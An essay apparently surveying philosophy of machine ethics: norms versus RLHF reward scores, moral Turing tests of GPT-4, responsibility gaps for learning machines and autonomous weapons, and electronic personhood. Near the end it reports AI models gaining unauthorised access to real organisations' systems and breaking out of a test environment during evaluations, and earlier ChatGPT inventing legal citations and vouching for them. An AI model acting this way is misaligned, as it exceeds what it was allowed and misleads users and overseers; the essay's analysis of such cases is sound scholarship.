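Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. A rule forbids a listed thing, such as printing a certain word. A norm, such as "do not assert what you have no evidence for", applies even in situations nobody has thought of, so no list of rules can replace it. In a 2023 American court case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and its reply was that they were. Sarma thinks the lawyers treated ChatGPT like a witness, who is obliged to have evidence, when it was only producing the kind of answer its training favoured.

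Sarma argues that a system must meet two conditions to be governed by norms. First, it must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit, however large, can justify crossing them. Sarma calls this incommensurability, meaning that the boundary is not on the same scale as the benefits. Second, when the system detects that it is about to cross such a boundary, it must be able to stop because going on is forbidden, not because stopping scores higher. Sarma imagines a pilot in a storm whose instruments contradict one another. An autopilot keeps calculating the best course from meaningless readings, while the pilot feels alarm and breaks off what they are doing.

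Developers have trained many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Once a model has learned to predict text, people rank its answers, and the developers train another program, the reward model, to predict these rankings by giving each answer a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Sarma objects to the use of a single score. Suppose the reward model in effect adds marks for honesty to marks for helpfulness. If a lawyer asks for a precedent that does not exist, an answer that admits this might get 5 for honesty and 1 for helpfulness, a total of 6. An invented case might get −2 for honesty and 9 for helpfulness, a total of 7, so training will favour the invented case. The developers could increase the penalty for dishonesty, but a large enough gain in helpfulness would still outweigh it. Sarma also rejects an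 infinite penalty, because it is mathematically unstable and still a form of maximising. Sarma concludes that a system trained this way has no absolute boundaries, and that its false statements and flattery result from its design, so more training of the same kind cannot cure them.

The argument is right about the training score, but training that uses one scale can produce a model that does not weigh everything on one scale. Once training is over, the language model does not need the reward model to run. Natural selection in effect scores animals only by how many descendants they leave, but it produced people who would not sell their children at any price. Sarma says that people, unlike language models, have something in them that optimisation does not fully determine. That may be true, but to show that a trained model has nothing of the kind, we would have to study the model as well as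 how its developers trained it.

The two conditions are also very demanding. A consistent utilitarian thinks any act could be right if enough depended on it, and so has no absolute boundaries, except perhaps the duty to do the most good. It is hard to see how such a person could be an agent on Sarma's account. Yet most of us think utilitarians respond to moral reasons, even if they sometimes do so wrongly.

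### Experiments on language models

A language model might do very well in experiments on moral judgement even if the critics are right. Aharoni (2024) applied the moral Turing test to OpenAI's GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated the quality of moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, without knowing who or what had written each one. They rated the model's reasoning higher than the people's on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy it seemed. When then asked whether a person or a computer had written each evaluation, they were right significantly more often than chance.

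GPT-4 therefore failed the original test and did well on something close to the comparative one. Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen this combination when they worried that people might recognise a machine because it was better than a human. Readers might have recognised GPT-4 by its better arguments or merely by its style, and the experiment does not show which. Either way, it failed for a different reason from the one Stahl expected. He thought a computer would miss what mattered in a situation, but readers would hardly have rated GPT-4's reasoning so highly if they thought it had done so.

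The ratings measure what readers think of a piece of writing. Readers may prefer an answer because it is clear and polite, and a popular moral view may still be mistaken. The result is good evidence that a model can write moral evaluations that ordinary people respect. Thomas and Hussain's objection to the test also applies to this result, because it concerns written evaluations and not conduct.

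In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) divide "ethical-moral intelligence" into expertise, sensitivity, coherence and transparency. Their experiment tests sensitivity by giving AI models a tragic trade-off, a choice in which two things of great moral importance conflict and one has to give way, as when a hospital has one liver and two dying children. A doctor who chose correctly but saw nothing terrible in the choice would have missed part of what makes it a moral one, so the design tests understanding better than simply asking which child to save. But people have written a great deal about such choices, and a model trained on their writing can express anguish whether or not it understands why anguish is appropriate.

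LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, argue that attempts to build a benchmark for ethics, a standard set of questions on which researchers can score every model, fail and will continue to fail. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, and finding other ways to evaluate whether a system is ethical. Unlike arithmetic problems, moral dilemmas have no answer key that everyone accepts. A model that scores 90 per cent on a moral benchmark has agreed nine times out of ten with the researchers who wrote the key, which shows that it was right only if they were.

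Experimenters can avoid some of this difficulty by changing the cases and seeing whether the answers change as they should. They might tell a model Stahl's story of the old lady many times, adding a lorry in some versions and changing the colour of her coat in others. If the lorry affects the model's judgement and the coat does not, and the model makes similar distinctions across hundreds of unfamiliar stories, then it can pick out what is morally relevant and is unlikely to have only memorised answers. Researchers could also give the model a task, such as handling a customer's complaint, and see whether the considerations it mentions when asked about ethics affect what it does when nobody mentions ethics.

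A functionalist would say that a model understands moral reasons if it passes enough tests of this kind and its inner workings use the right considerations in the right way, because there is nothing more to understanding them. Correct answers alone would not convince Sparrow, who thinks we also need to know who is giving them and whether the speaker could ever be sorry. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could accept that the model knew which considerations were relevant and still ask whether it cared about them any more than the sociopathic soldier does.

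## The objection that humans must answer for what machines do

If a care robot gives an old man the wrong drug and he dies, his daughter will want to know who should answer for it, whether or not the robot understood anything about ethics. Formosa and Ryan identify three worries in the philosophical writing on such cases. People may blame the robot when they should blame its maker or owner. There may be nobody they can fairly blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. And even if the robot deserved blame, it is unclear how anyone could punish it.

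Critics often raise these worries together, but misplaced blame and a responsibility gap cannot both occur in the same case. If the daughter is wrong to blame the robot because the blame belongs to the manufacturer, there is no gap, since a gap exists only when no human can rightly be blamed. A reply to one worry may therefore leave another unanswered, or even make it worse.

### Blaming the machine

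It can be hard to find the right person to blame even when the machine does not learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner studied the accidents and found software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and a poor response to early reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum, who studied the problem in computing, warned that people tend to say "it was the computer's fault", and that companies claim to own their software but disclaim responsibility for how it performs.

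A robot that seems to make its own decisions may be an even more convenient scapegoat. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots clearly are not. This gives some support to Johnson and Miller's fear about what people will do once they can call a machine accountable. But people can blame a robot and its manufacturer at the same time, so the evidence does not show that the manufacturer escapes blame.

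People can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After an accident, the press and the public tend to blame the pilot or the maintenance worker rather than the technology or the managers who chose it. A rule that some human must always answer for a machine could therefore make things worse unless it specified the right person.

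Formosa and Ryan reply that when a machine is not responsible at all, we should not treat it as if it were. We might pretend to blame it if that helped it improve, but we should remember that its developer, owner or user must answer for what it does. The principle is right, but it will not stop people from blaming machines, and a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to encourage them.

### Matthias and the learning machine

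Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that no human can rightly be blamed for what some learning machines do. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user by explaining what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes neither the user nor the manufacturer has control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a technician steering a vehicle there may lose it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame in that case, and society bears the loss.

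Matthias then imagines that the Mars vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which kinds of ground are hard to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on what it had learned on Mars.

In a more everyday example from Matthias, a company installs lifts that learn from the flow of people through its building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lifts have to keep learning while in use because the traffic changes, as when a conference fills one floor for a week. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Engineers may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually become as short as possible, but this does not help them predict how long a particular person will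 wait on a particular day. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

In his account, programmers lose control gradually. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any mistake. One who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned and has to test it to find out, and one who uses simulated evolution to produce a program has not even written the program. The responsibility gap consists of the cases in which nobody had enough control over what a machine did to take responsibility for it.

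The argument is weak where it moves from being unable to predict a particular harm to not being responsible for it. A man who lets a tiger loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will attack, but we still blame him because he could foresee the kind of harm it would do. The makers of the lifts likewise knew that some passengers would wait too long. Matthias accepts in a footnote that they might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he doubts that society has much choice about using learning machines. He says that tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simpler machines, and that most people would not want to leave these tasks undone.

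*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* gives the opposite answer. It argues that if people release machines for which no human is responsible, they have decided to trust certain learning algorithms and to do without the social practices that assign responsibility. On this view, people create a responsibility gap and can be asked why they did.

A smaller gap in responsibility remains when a manufacturer tests a machine thoroughly and warns its buyers, but the machine still hurts someone in a way no one had reason to expect. The same can happen with a new drug or a bridge, and we call it an accident. Learning machines may cause more such accidents without raising a new moral problem. To find a new problem, we need a case in which the machine does something that would be a crime, not just bad luck, if a person did it.

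### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, supplies one. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Its sensors were working and its orders were clear. It had reasons of its own, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge instead. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

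1. An army may use a type of weapon only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If the weapon chooses its own targets, that someone must be its programmer, the commander who deployed it or the weapon itself.
3. We cannot justly hold any of them responsible.
4. Therefore, an army may not use weapons that choose their own targets.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. If nobody takes responsibility for killing people, he says, we treat those people like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

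He then considers each candidate. The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, an autonomous weapon can make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

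Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and has to answer for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the comparison with autonomous weapons is fair if "autonomous" just means "unpredictable". But armies want these weapons because they hope the weapons will select targets better than a shell does. If a weapon really chooses, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and we would be punishing her for a decision she did not make.

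The last candidate for responsibility is the weapon itself. Sparrow thinks that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it. We could lock the machine up or destroy it, but he thinks that neither would be punishment unless the machine suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us, so that if we punished it and then learned that a different aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a person. It would then be one of the army's soldiers, so using it would defeat the army's purpose of fighting without risking its soldiers' lives.

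An army could avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve every attack. The manager of the United States Army's robot programme assured Sparrow that the Army would do this. Sparrow expects this to work only for a while. Air combat is becoming too fast for people to make decisions, an enemy can jam the radio link between the weapon and its operator, and once one country removes the operator, its rivals will be under pressure to do the same. Even a pilot who decides when to fire may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

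### Child soldiers

Sparrow's third premise seems to need a weapon that is independent enough for its choices not to be the commander's, but not so independent that it is responsible for them itself. Sparrow replies that child soldiers already meet both conditions. A nine-year-old boy with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but he does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks that autonomous weapons will soon reach this intermediate level of independence and will probably stay there.

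The comparison shows that the region exists, but it also gives us a reason to blame the commander. If child soldiers massacre a village, we blame the man who armed them, all the more because they were children. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Sparrow could answer that the court convicted Lubanga for what he did to the children, not for what they did to others. He could add that an officer who deploys a well-tested weapon on her government's orders is nothing like Lubanga.

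This answer is fair, but it narrows the gap. If the officer sends the weapon to destroy a column of tanks and it does so, she is responsible for the resulting deaths. A gap appears only when the weapon does something she did not intend and had no reason to expect. If that happened often, she would have reason to expect it and would be reckless to use the weapon again. If it happened very rarely, the weapon would not *typically* leave deaths for which nobody is responsible, and Sparrow's first premise would not rule it out.

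Other philosophers reject the method of elimination. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem. Sparrow considers the programmer and the commander separately, and holds neither responsible because neither controlled what the weapon did. But several people can share responsibility for an outcome that none of them controlled alone. In an army, one officer may have approved the weapon, another trained its operators and a third chosen where to send it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

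### A program that rewrites itself

Matthias and Sparrow think that designers lose responsibility as their machines gain the power to change. Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf tested this idea in 2008, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, by taking that power to its extreme. They picture a program as controlled by a table, in effect a list of what the program does in each situation. In the simplest program, nothing can alter the table. A user who cannot see the table may think the program is making choices, but the designer knows that it is only looking up entries. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf say that this program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

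A program at the other extreme can rewrite its whole table. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf allow, for the sake of argument, that such a program can learn and have intentions in a technical sense, and that it meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They hold that its designer still has strong moral responsibility. If they are right, people can call a program a moral agent and still hold its designer responsible.

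Matthias's lift example helps show why this is plausible. Suppose the lifts start with a rule that no one should wait more than five minutes, and the makers let them rewrite every rule, including that one. The lifts drop the rule, and the executive misses his meeting. Although the makers did not decide to keep him waiting, they chose to let the lifts change the rule when they could easily have made it permanent. They gave up control on purpose, so they can hardly use their lack of control as an excuse.

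This is a good reason to blame the makers for allowing the change, but a weaker one for holding them responsible for everything the lifts did afterwards, as if they had written the new rules themselves. That may be why Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf call the designer's responsibility "full" for the fixed program and only "strong" for the one that rewrites itself. If there is a responsibility gap, it is the difference between the two.

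### Robots as junior partners

Google and Tesla assigned responsibility differently after two road accidents in 2016. In February one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, collided with a truck that its sensors had not detected. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

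Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, uses these accidents to argue that there are fewer responsibility gaps than Matthias and Sparrow think. He agrees that driverless cars and military robots are agents, since they pursue goals, respond to their surroundings and follow rules. But he argues that they do not act independently, because people give them their goals, watch how they perform, and stop or update them if the results are unsatisfactory. He therefore sees the robot as a junior partner, like a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he had the idea, supervises the robbery and would take over if necessary.

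If this is right, the difficult question is which of the people involved is most responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who can start or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is in the best position to monitor it and who understands in general how it works. We should also consider who owns it and what each person's job is. For the Google car, whose makers monitored and updated it, the answers suggest that the engineers are most responsible. For the Tesla, they suggest that the driver is, if he really was supervising. The answers are less clear when a customer chooses the destination and the manufacturer keeps changing the software, and Nyholm does not try to settle such cases.

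It is odd to say that a car collaborates with its driver, because collaborators usually know that they are working together. But Nyholm's argument does not depend on the word "collaborates". Even if the car is only a tool, the people who start and supervise it are responsible for how they use it.

The more serious problem is deciding what counts as supervision. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose argument Nyholm reports, think crashes in automated cars will be so rare that we can't expect the people inside to stay alert enough to prevent them. If so, a driver who can take over in theory may have no real chance of doing so in the second before a crash, and calling him the supervisor makes him a moral crumple zone. We can get a fair answer from Nyholm's questions only if we take "who can stop it?" to mean "who had a realistic chance to stop it?"

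Nyholm also accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost all control of advanced robots. Part of his disagreement with Sparrow is about what armies will build. Nyholm says that we must design weapons and cars that we can control or at least stop, while Sparrow expects military competition to produce weapons that nobody supervises.

Formosa and Ryan draw on Nyholm's later work on "responsibility networks", in which many people share responsibility for what a machine does. They compare the machine's owner to a dog's owner, who may have to answer for a bite although she does not fully control the dog. Networks are a good answer to the problem of many hands. If a manager cut the testing budget, an engineer ignored a warning and an operator skipped her training, each has something to answer for, even if no single lapse would have caused the accident. But if all three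 took reasonable care, treating them as a network does not make any of them blameworthy.

### Paying without blame

Formosa and Ryan think that a real responsibility gap arises when a machine is partly responsible for what it does, because its makers and owners are then not fully responsible. They seem to assume that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, so that any share the machine has reduces the share left for people. But responsibility usually isn't divided this way. If two men push a car off a cliff together, neither can claim to be only half responsible. A machine could likewise have some responsibility without reducing anyone else's.

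They propose to fill the gap by regulation. For example, the law could make the manufacturers or owners of driverless cars fully liable for them. This would be a form of strict liability, which requires people to pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin prefer to share the cost among everyone who uses such cars, through a tax or compulsory insurance. They worry that manufacturers might not develop the cars at all if they had to pay. They also think it unfair to single out the user whose car hits someone, because every user imposed the same risk and this one was just unlucky. If a million people used such cars, and compensation for crashes that were no one's fault came to 10 million euros a year, each user would pay 10 euros a year.

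Insurance meets part of the worry about the responsibility gap. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but a parliament can change only legal responsibility. It can require manufacturers to compensate victims, but no law can make a careful engineer deserve blame. Insurance therefore ensures that someone pays the injured cyclist's medical bills without settling whether anyone did wrong.

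Danaher has argued that this will leave a "retribution gap", because people who have lost a relative often want to see someone punished. Formosa and Ryan agree that insurance will not satisfy everyone. But wanting to punish someone does not show that anyone deserves punishment. If nobody was at fault, the wish is understandable but mistaken, and the main danger is that people will punish whoever was most closely involved.

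Compensation is less satisfactory in Sparrow's case. An army could pay the families of the soldiers it bombed, but Sparrow thinks it also owes them an account of who decided to kill the soldiers and why. The army could name an officer in advance who agrees to answer for each weapon, much as a ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while he is asleep. Sparrow objects that this would be unfair to the officer, and it would be if she went to prison for an atrocity she could not have prevented. But she could instead answer for it by explaining what happened or resigning, and it is not clearly unfair to expect this of someone who accepted the post on those terms.

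### Holding the machine responsible

None of these replies shows how anyone could hold the machine itself to account. Formosa and Ryan suggest that if a machine were fully responsible, like Moor's full ethical agents, we could blame it, refuse to cooperate with it or deny it what it wants, even if prison would make no sense. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, defends the possibility of such machines. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, like Courtenage, had compared designed agents to manipulated people. Gudmunsen replies that no mainstream theory of responsibility rules out a designed agent being responsible. Most philosophers think, however, that no existing machine is such an agent.

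In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) argues that we can already hold machines responsible in some ways but not in others. He contrasts two views of responsibility. On the first, a person is either responsible or not before anyone reacts to what she did, and we can only find out which. On the second, responsibility is a process that begins when we hold one another responsible. Parents follow the second view when they make a small girl apologise for breaking a plate. They do not think she fully deserves blame, but by treating her as if she had to answer for it, they teach her to do so.

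If the second view is correct, we could do something similar with machines. A hospital might require a diagnostic program to explain its mistakes, correct it, and stop using it for certain patients if it did not improve, without claiming that it deserved to suffer. Sparrow would call this maintenance. His objection, which The Gradient calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, assumes that punishment has to hurt. If we punish mainly to prevent further harm, retraining the program may serve the same purpose, so Tigard's approach can answer the objection. It does not answer people who think we punish because wrongdoers deserve it, since nothing we can do to the program would count as punishment in their view.

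Holding a program to account may also make misplaced blame more likely. When a small child breaks a neighbour's plate, her parents make her say sorry, but they also pay for the plate. A hospital could announce that it had held its program to account without compensating the patients the program had harmed.

### Electronic persons

Legal personhood for machines is a useful test of these arguments because it would give people somebody new to hold responsible. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued, such as a human being or a company. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making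 good any damage they caused.

In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics wrote an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personality for robots. They argued that the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal status suited them. The experts said that robots with the status of human beings would acquire human rights, and that robots with the status of companies would need people to represent and direct them, which robots do not have. In 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems did not need legal personality.

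Making robots electronic persons would affect each of the three worries differently. A robot with enough money of its own would close the responsibility gap if the gap means only that victims have nobody to sue, though insurance would do so more simply. Money would not help if the gap means that nobody deserves blame. Sparrow would still say that we could not punish the robot, because owning money would not make it capable of suffering. And people would find it easier to escape blame. A company could give a dangerous robot legal personality and 100,000 euros, and if the robot then did 2 million euros' worth of damage, the victims would recover only 5 per cent of their losses.

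In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes a limited form of legal personhood for AI systems that does not depend on whether they are conscious. Brensing distinguishes moral status, which concerns what we owe to something, from legal agency, which concerns the rights and duties the law assigns it. A company, for example, has legal agency although nobody thinks it can be hurt, and in most countries an animal has no legal agency although it may have moral status. An AI system could therefore have legal agency while we remained unsure about its moral status.

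In Brensing's scheme, each AI system would act through an operating company set up for a specific purpose. A holding company run by people would own the operating company and could undo the arrangement. Brensing is developing a trial using limited companies in the European Union. The scheme answers the experts' complaint that a robot has no people behind it, since people would run the holding company. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has warned that people could use companies run by algorithms to evade responsibility. Brensing replies that the holding company would be ultimately liable.

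But if the holding company has to pay whenever the operating company cannot, people are answering for the AI system, as they could have done without giving it any legal status. The operating company might still be useful, for example to keep the system's money and contracts in one place, but it does not fill a gap in responsibility. Brensing accepts that holding developers and owners responsible works as long as they have real control, and intends the scheme for future systems over which they have none. Like Sparrow's officer, the holding company would then answer for decisions it could not control, though it would have less reason to complain because it chose to go into business.

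When AI agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, the companies answered for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its own models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Anthropic had trained the Claude models and ran them without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the first three incidents also involved a misconfiguration in another party's test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access,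 although Claude was connected to the internet. If testers gave a person the same false assurance, even by mistake, she would have some excuse and the testers would have to explain their error. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to transcripts and to the company's employees. Such an investigation can establish who made which decisions without first settling whether Claude is a moral agent, but it may still find that everyone took reasonable care and that nobody is to blame.

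## The dispute over whether such machines should be built

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to make machines that reason morally. They set aside whether engineers could build such machines. They want to shift the burden of proof to machine ethicists, whose work was attracting money and publicity. In the meantime, they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

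"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" says that machine ethicists have offered six reasons for building moral machines, but it discusses seven: that moral machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that complex robots need them, that the public would trust them, that they would refuse immoral orders, that they would reason better than we do, and that building them would teach us about morality. The paper argues that these reasons look convincing mainly because people combine them, reasoning that robots are coming and can hurt people, so they need morals.

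Eight machine ethicists and commentators replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They answered separately because they disagree with one another, and some agree with the critics about particular reasons. Formosa and Ryan also examined all seven reasons and concluded that some machines should be artificial moral agents, but others, such as toasters, should not.

### Moral situations and moral roles

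The claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable starts from the spread of robots into hospitals, homes and armies. Sales of professional service robots rose by a quarter in 2015, to 41,060. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, who adds that any everyday decision can become a moral one if whatever the robot does might harm somebody. They reply that this covers far too many machines. Factory robots have killed workers, and an internet-connected fridge can also do harm if harm includes leaking personal data, but nobody thinks the fridge needs to reason about ethics.

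They then distinguish a machine that is in a morally charged situation from one to which people have given a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home spends its day among frail people. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable but do not expect it to think about right and wrong. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for patterns of breathing and speech associated with a heart attack. A life may depend on the call, but Corti only gives its finding to the operator, who decides what to do and so keeps the moral role.

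This distinction creates a dilemma for machine ethicists. If they mean only that robots will be in morally charged situations, the same is true of a microwave in a hospital. If they mean that people will inevitably give robots moral roles, Corti is a counterexample, because it is useful without a moral role.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa answers that Corti proves little because it only supports a person who does the job. If the emergency service replaced its operators with a program, two people might call at once when only one ambulance was free, and the program might put their chances of a heart attack at 70 and 40 per cent. Corti would report those figures, but the new program would have to choose who gets the ambulance. Fossa concludes that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, anyone who automates the whole task also hands over the moral role.

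But automation requires moral reasoning in the machine only where the designers cannot settle the moral questions beforehand. Moor's cash machine does part of a bank clerk's job without any moral reasoning, because its engineers knew in advance the right response to each withdrawal. If the emergency service had already decided to send the ambulance to whoever was at greatest risk, its program would not need moral reasoning either.

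Defenders of artificial moral agents disagree about whether such machines are inevitable. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, and pointed out in 2019 that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. Erica Neely, a philosopher, thinks it is too late to stop, because people keep making machines more general and she finds it implausible that they will halt just before the machines need morals. Even if she is right, that would not be a reason to build them, as Formosa and Ryan accept, but only a reason to prepare for them.

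### Whether safe machines are enough

Preventing harm is a better reason, since everybody wants robots not to hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we already know how to make dangerous machines safer. We put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and we keep chainsaws away from children. Before machine ethics, nobody had proposed to solve such problems by giving machines moral reasoning. Ethics also covers rights, freedom and what makes a life good, so avoiding injury to people is not enough to make a machine moral. If the aim is to prevent harm, they say, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe rather than moral.

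Formosa and Ryan think designers don't have to choose between safe robots and moral ones, because a robot can be both. They describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. In these cases, they say, a machine needs moral judgement only if passing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

In the first kind of case, someone will be harmed if the machine does nothing. A safe robot will not knock you into a river, but it will not try to get you out if you fall in. This shows that "does no damage" is too narrow a specification, but not that the robot has to reason about ethics. Engineers could build a poolside device that detects a drowning swimmer and throws a float, and we would call it safety equipment. A moral question would arise only if the rescue required giving up something else that mattered, for example if two swimmers were drowning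 and the device had one float.

That would make it an example of the second kind, where one person's safety conflicts with another's. A robot nurse may have one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. Formosa and Ryan's main example is a driverless car that must either drive on and kill several people or swerve and kill one. Better brakes will make such dilemmas rarer but won't eliminate them, and when one occurs there is no time to ask a human. The car has to do something, and Formosa and Ryan think it should be able to weigh the moral considerations.

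Someone has to weigh them, but it need not be the car. Alejandro Rosas, who defends artificial moral agents, thinks that the law should constrain how cars respond to these dilemmas and that programmers should build in those constraints, so that the car only has to work out the facts. Legislators might require every car to brake hard and stay in its lane. That would be a disputable moral decision, but people would make it, and they would have months to think about it.

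Anderson and Anderson raise a further difficulty for the example. They think a machine should not act on its own where there is no consensus about what is right, and philosophers have argued about swerving for decades. Formosa and Ryan answer that driverless cars could save thousands of lives a year, so there is also a moral objection to keeping them off the road. This is a good argument for driverless cars but a weaker one for cars that reason about ethics, because nearly all of those lives would be saved by preventing crashes in which the driver was drunk, wasn't watching the road or braked too late, which doesn't require ethical reasoning.

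A programmer could also give the car a general rule, such as minimising the expected number of deaths. Suppose three pedestrians are ahead, each with a 20 per cent chance of dying if the car brakes and stays in its lane, and a cyclist in the next lane has an 80 per cent chance of dying if the car swerves. Staying in lane means 0.6 expected deaths and swerving means 0.8, so the car stays. Formosa and Ryan could call this car an explicit ethical agent if the program represents the rule as a moral one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call the same car, with the same code, a safe car, since all it does is reduce casualties.

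The third kind of case, where safety conflicts with something else that matters, cannot be relabelled in this way. A robot designed only for safety would try to make sure a patient always took her medicine, even if she had decided not to. Fossa imagines a very ill woman, still of sound mind, who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. It has done nothing unsafe, but many of us would think that it, or whoever set it to work, had wronged her.

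Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that the robot should stop and call a nurse. Often it should, because a missed tablet seldom requires a decision within seconds. But the robot would then have to determine when to call. Reporting every refusal would override a woman who wants to keep her decision private, but reporting none could leave someone who is confused in danger. When to call depends on the drug, the number of doses she has missed and her state of mind, so a designer will find it hard to fix in advance. Moral reasoning in a machine would be useful here, if engineers could make it reliable.

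Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, would put safety first and allow moral judgement only within the limits safety sets. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user take the controls because her independence matters, but locks her out again if she is about to hit someone. This approach works for a wheelchair, but it would not help in the case of the woman who has stopped eating, because the question there is whether her safety should come first.

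Winfield defends calling a robot "moral" even if it only keeps people safe. If you stop a child from walking into a hole while she is looking at her phone, you keep her safe, and you also do something good because you meant to help her. Winfield accepts that a robot has no intentions, but says that it embodies the good intentions of its designers. However, a barrier around the hole also embodies its designers' good intentions, and it is not considered a moral agent.

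### Complex machines and closed settings

The familiar argument for functional morality, the argument from complexity, is that if engineers cannot foresee every situation a complex robot will meet, the robot needs some ethical judgement of its own.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend limiting where such machines operate. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move in the board game Go, but this troubled nobody because the program could do nothing else. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins anticipate the reply that people are unpredictable too. They answer that society imprisons people who do serious harm and that most of us can assume a stranger will not hurt us on purpose. Neely calls this a double standard because we imprison people who have broken the rules, not everyone who might, and it is unclear why we should assume the worst only of machines.

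Driverless cars cannot be confined to a game board as game-playing programs can, so in later work Robbins suggested "envelopment", Floridi's term for reshaping the surroundings to suit a machine. The cars would have their own zones, with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone outside the zones exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous than driverless cars. They add that even inside the zones, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get through the fence.

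So we cannot always confine a complex machine without losing much of its value. But moral reasoning would not necessarily make it less dangerous. Winfield observes that every robot is somewhat unpredictable because the world is, and denies that complexity gives any special reason to build artificial moral agents. Moral reasoning is also one more thing that may go wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Anderson and Anderson hope to avoid this by having one learned ethical principle govern everything the machine does. That would help if the principle handled new cases better than the rest of the program did, which engineers would have to test.

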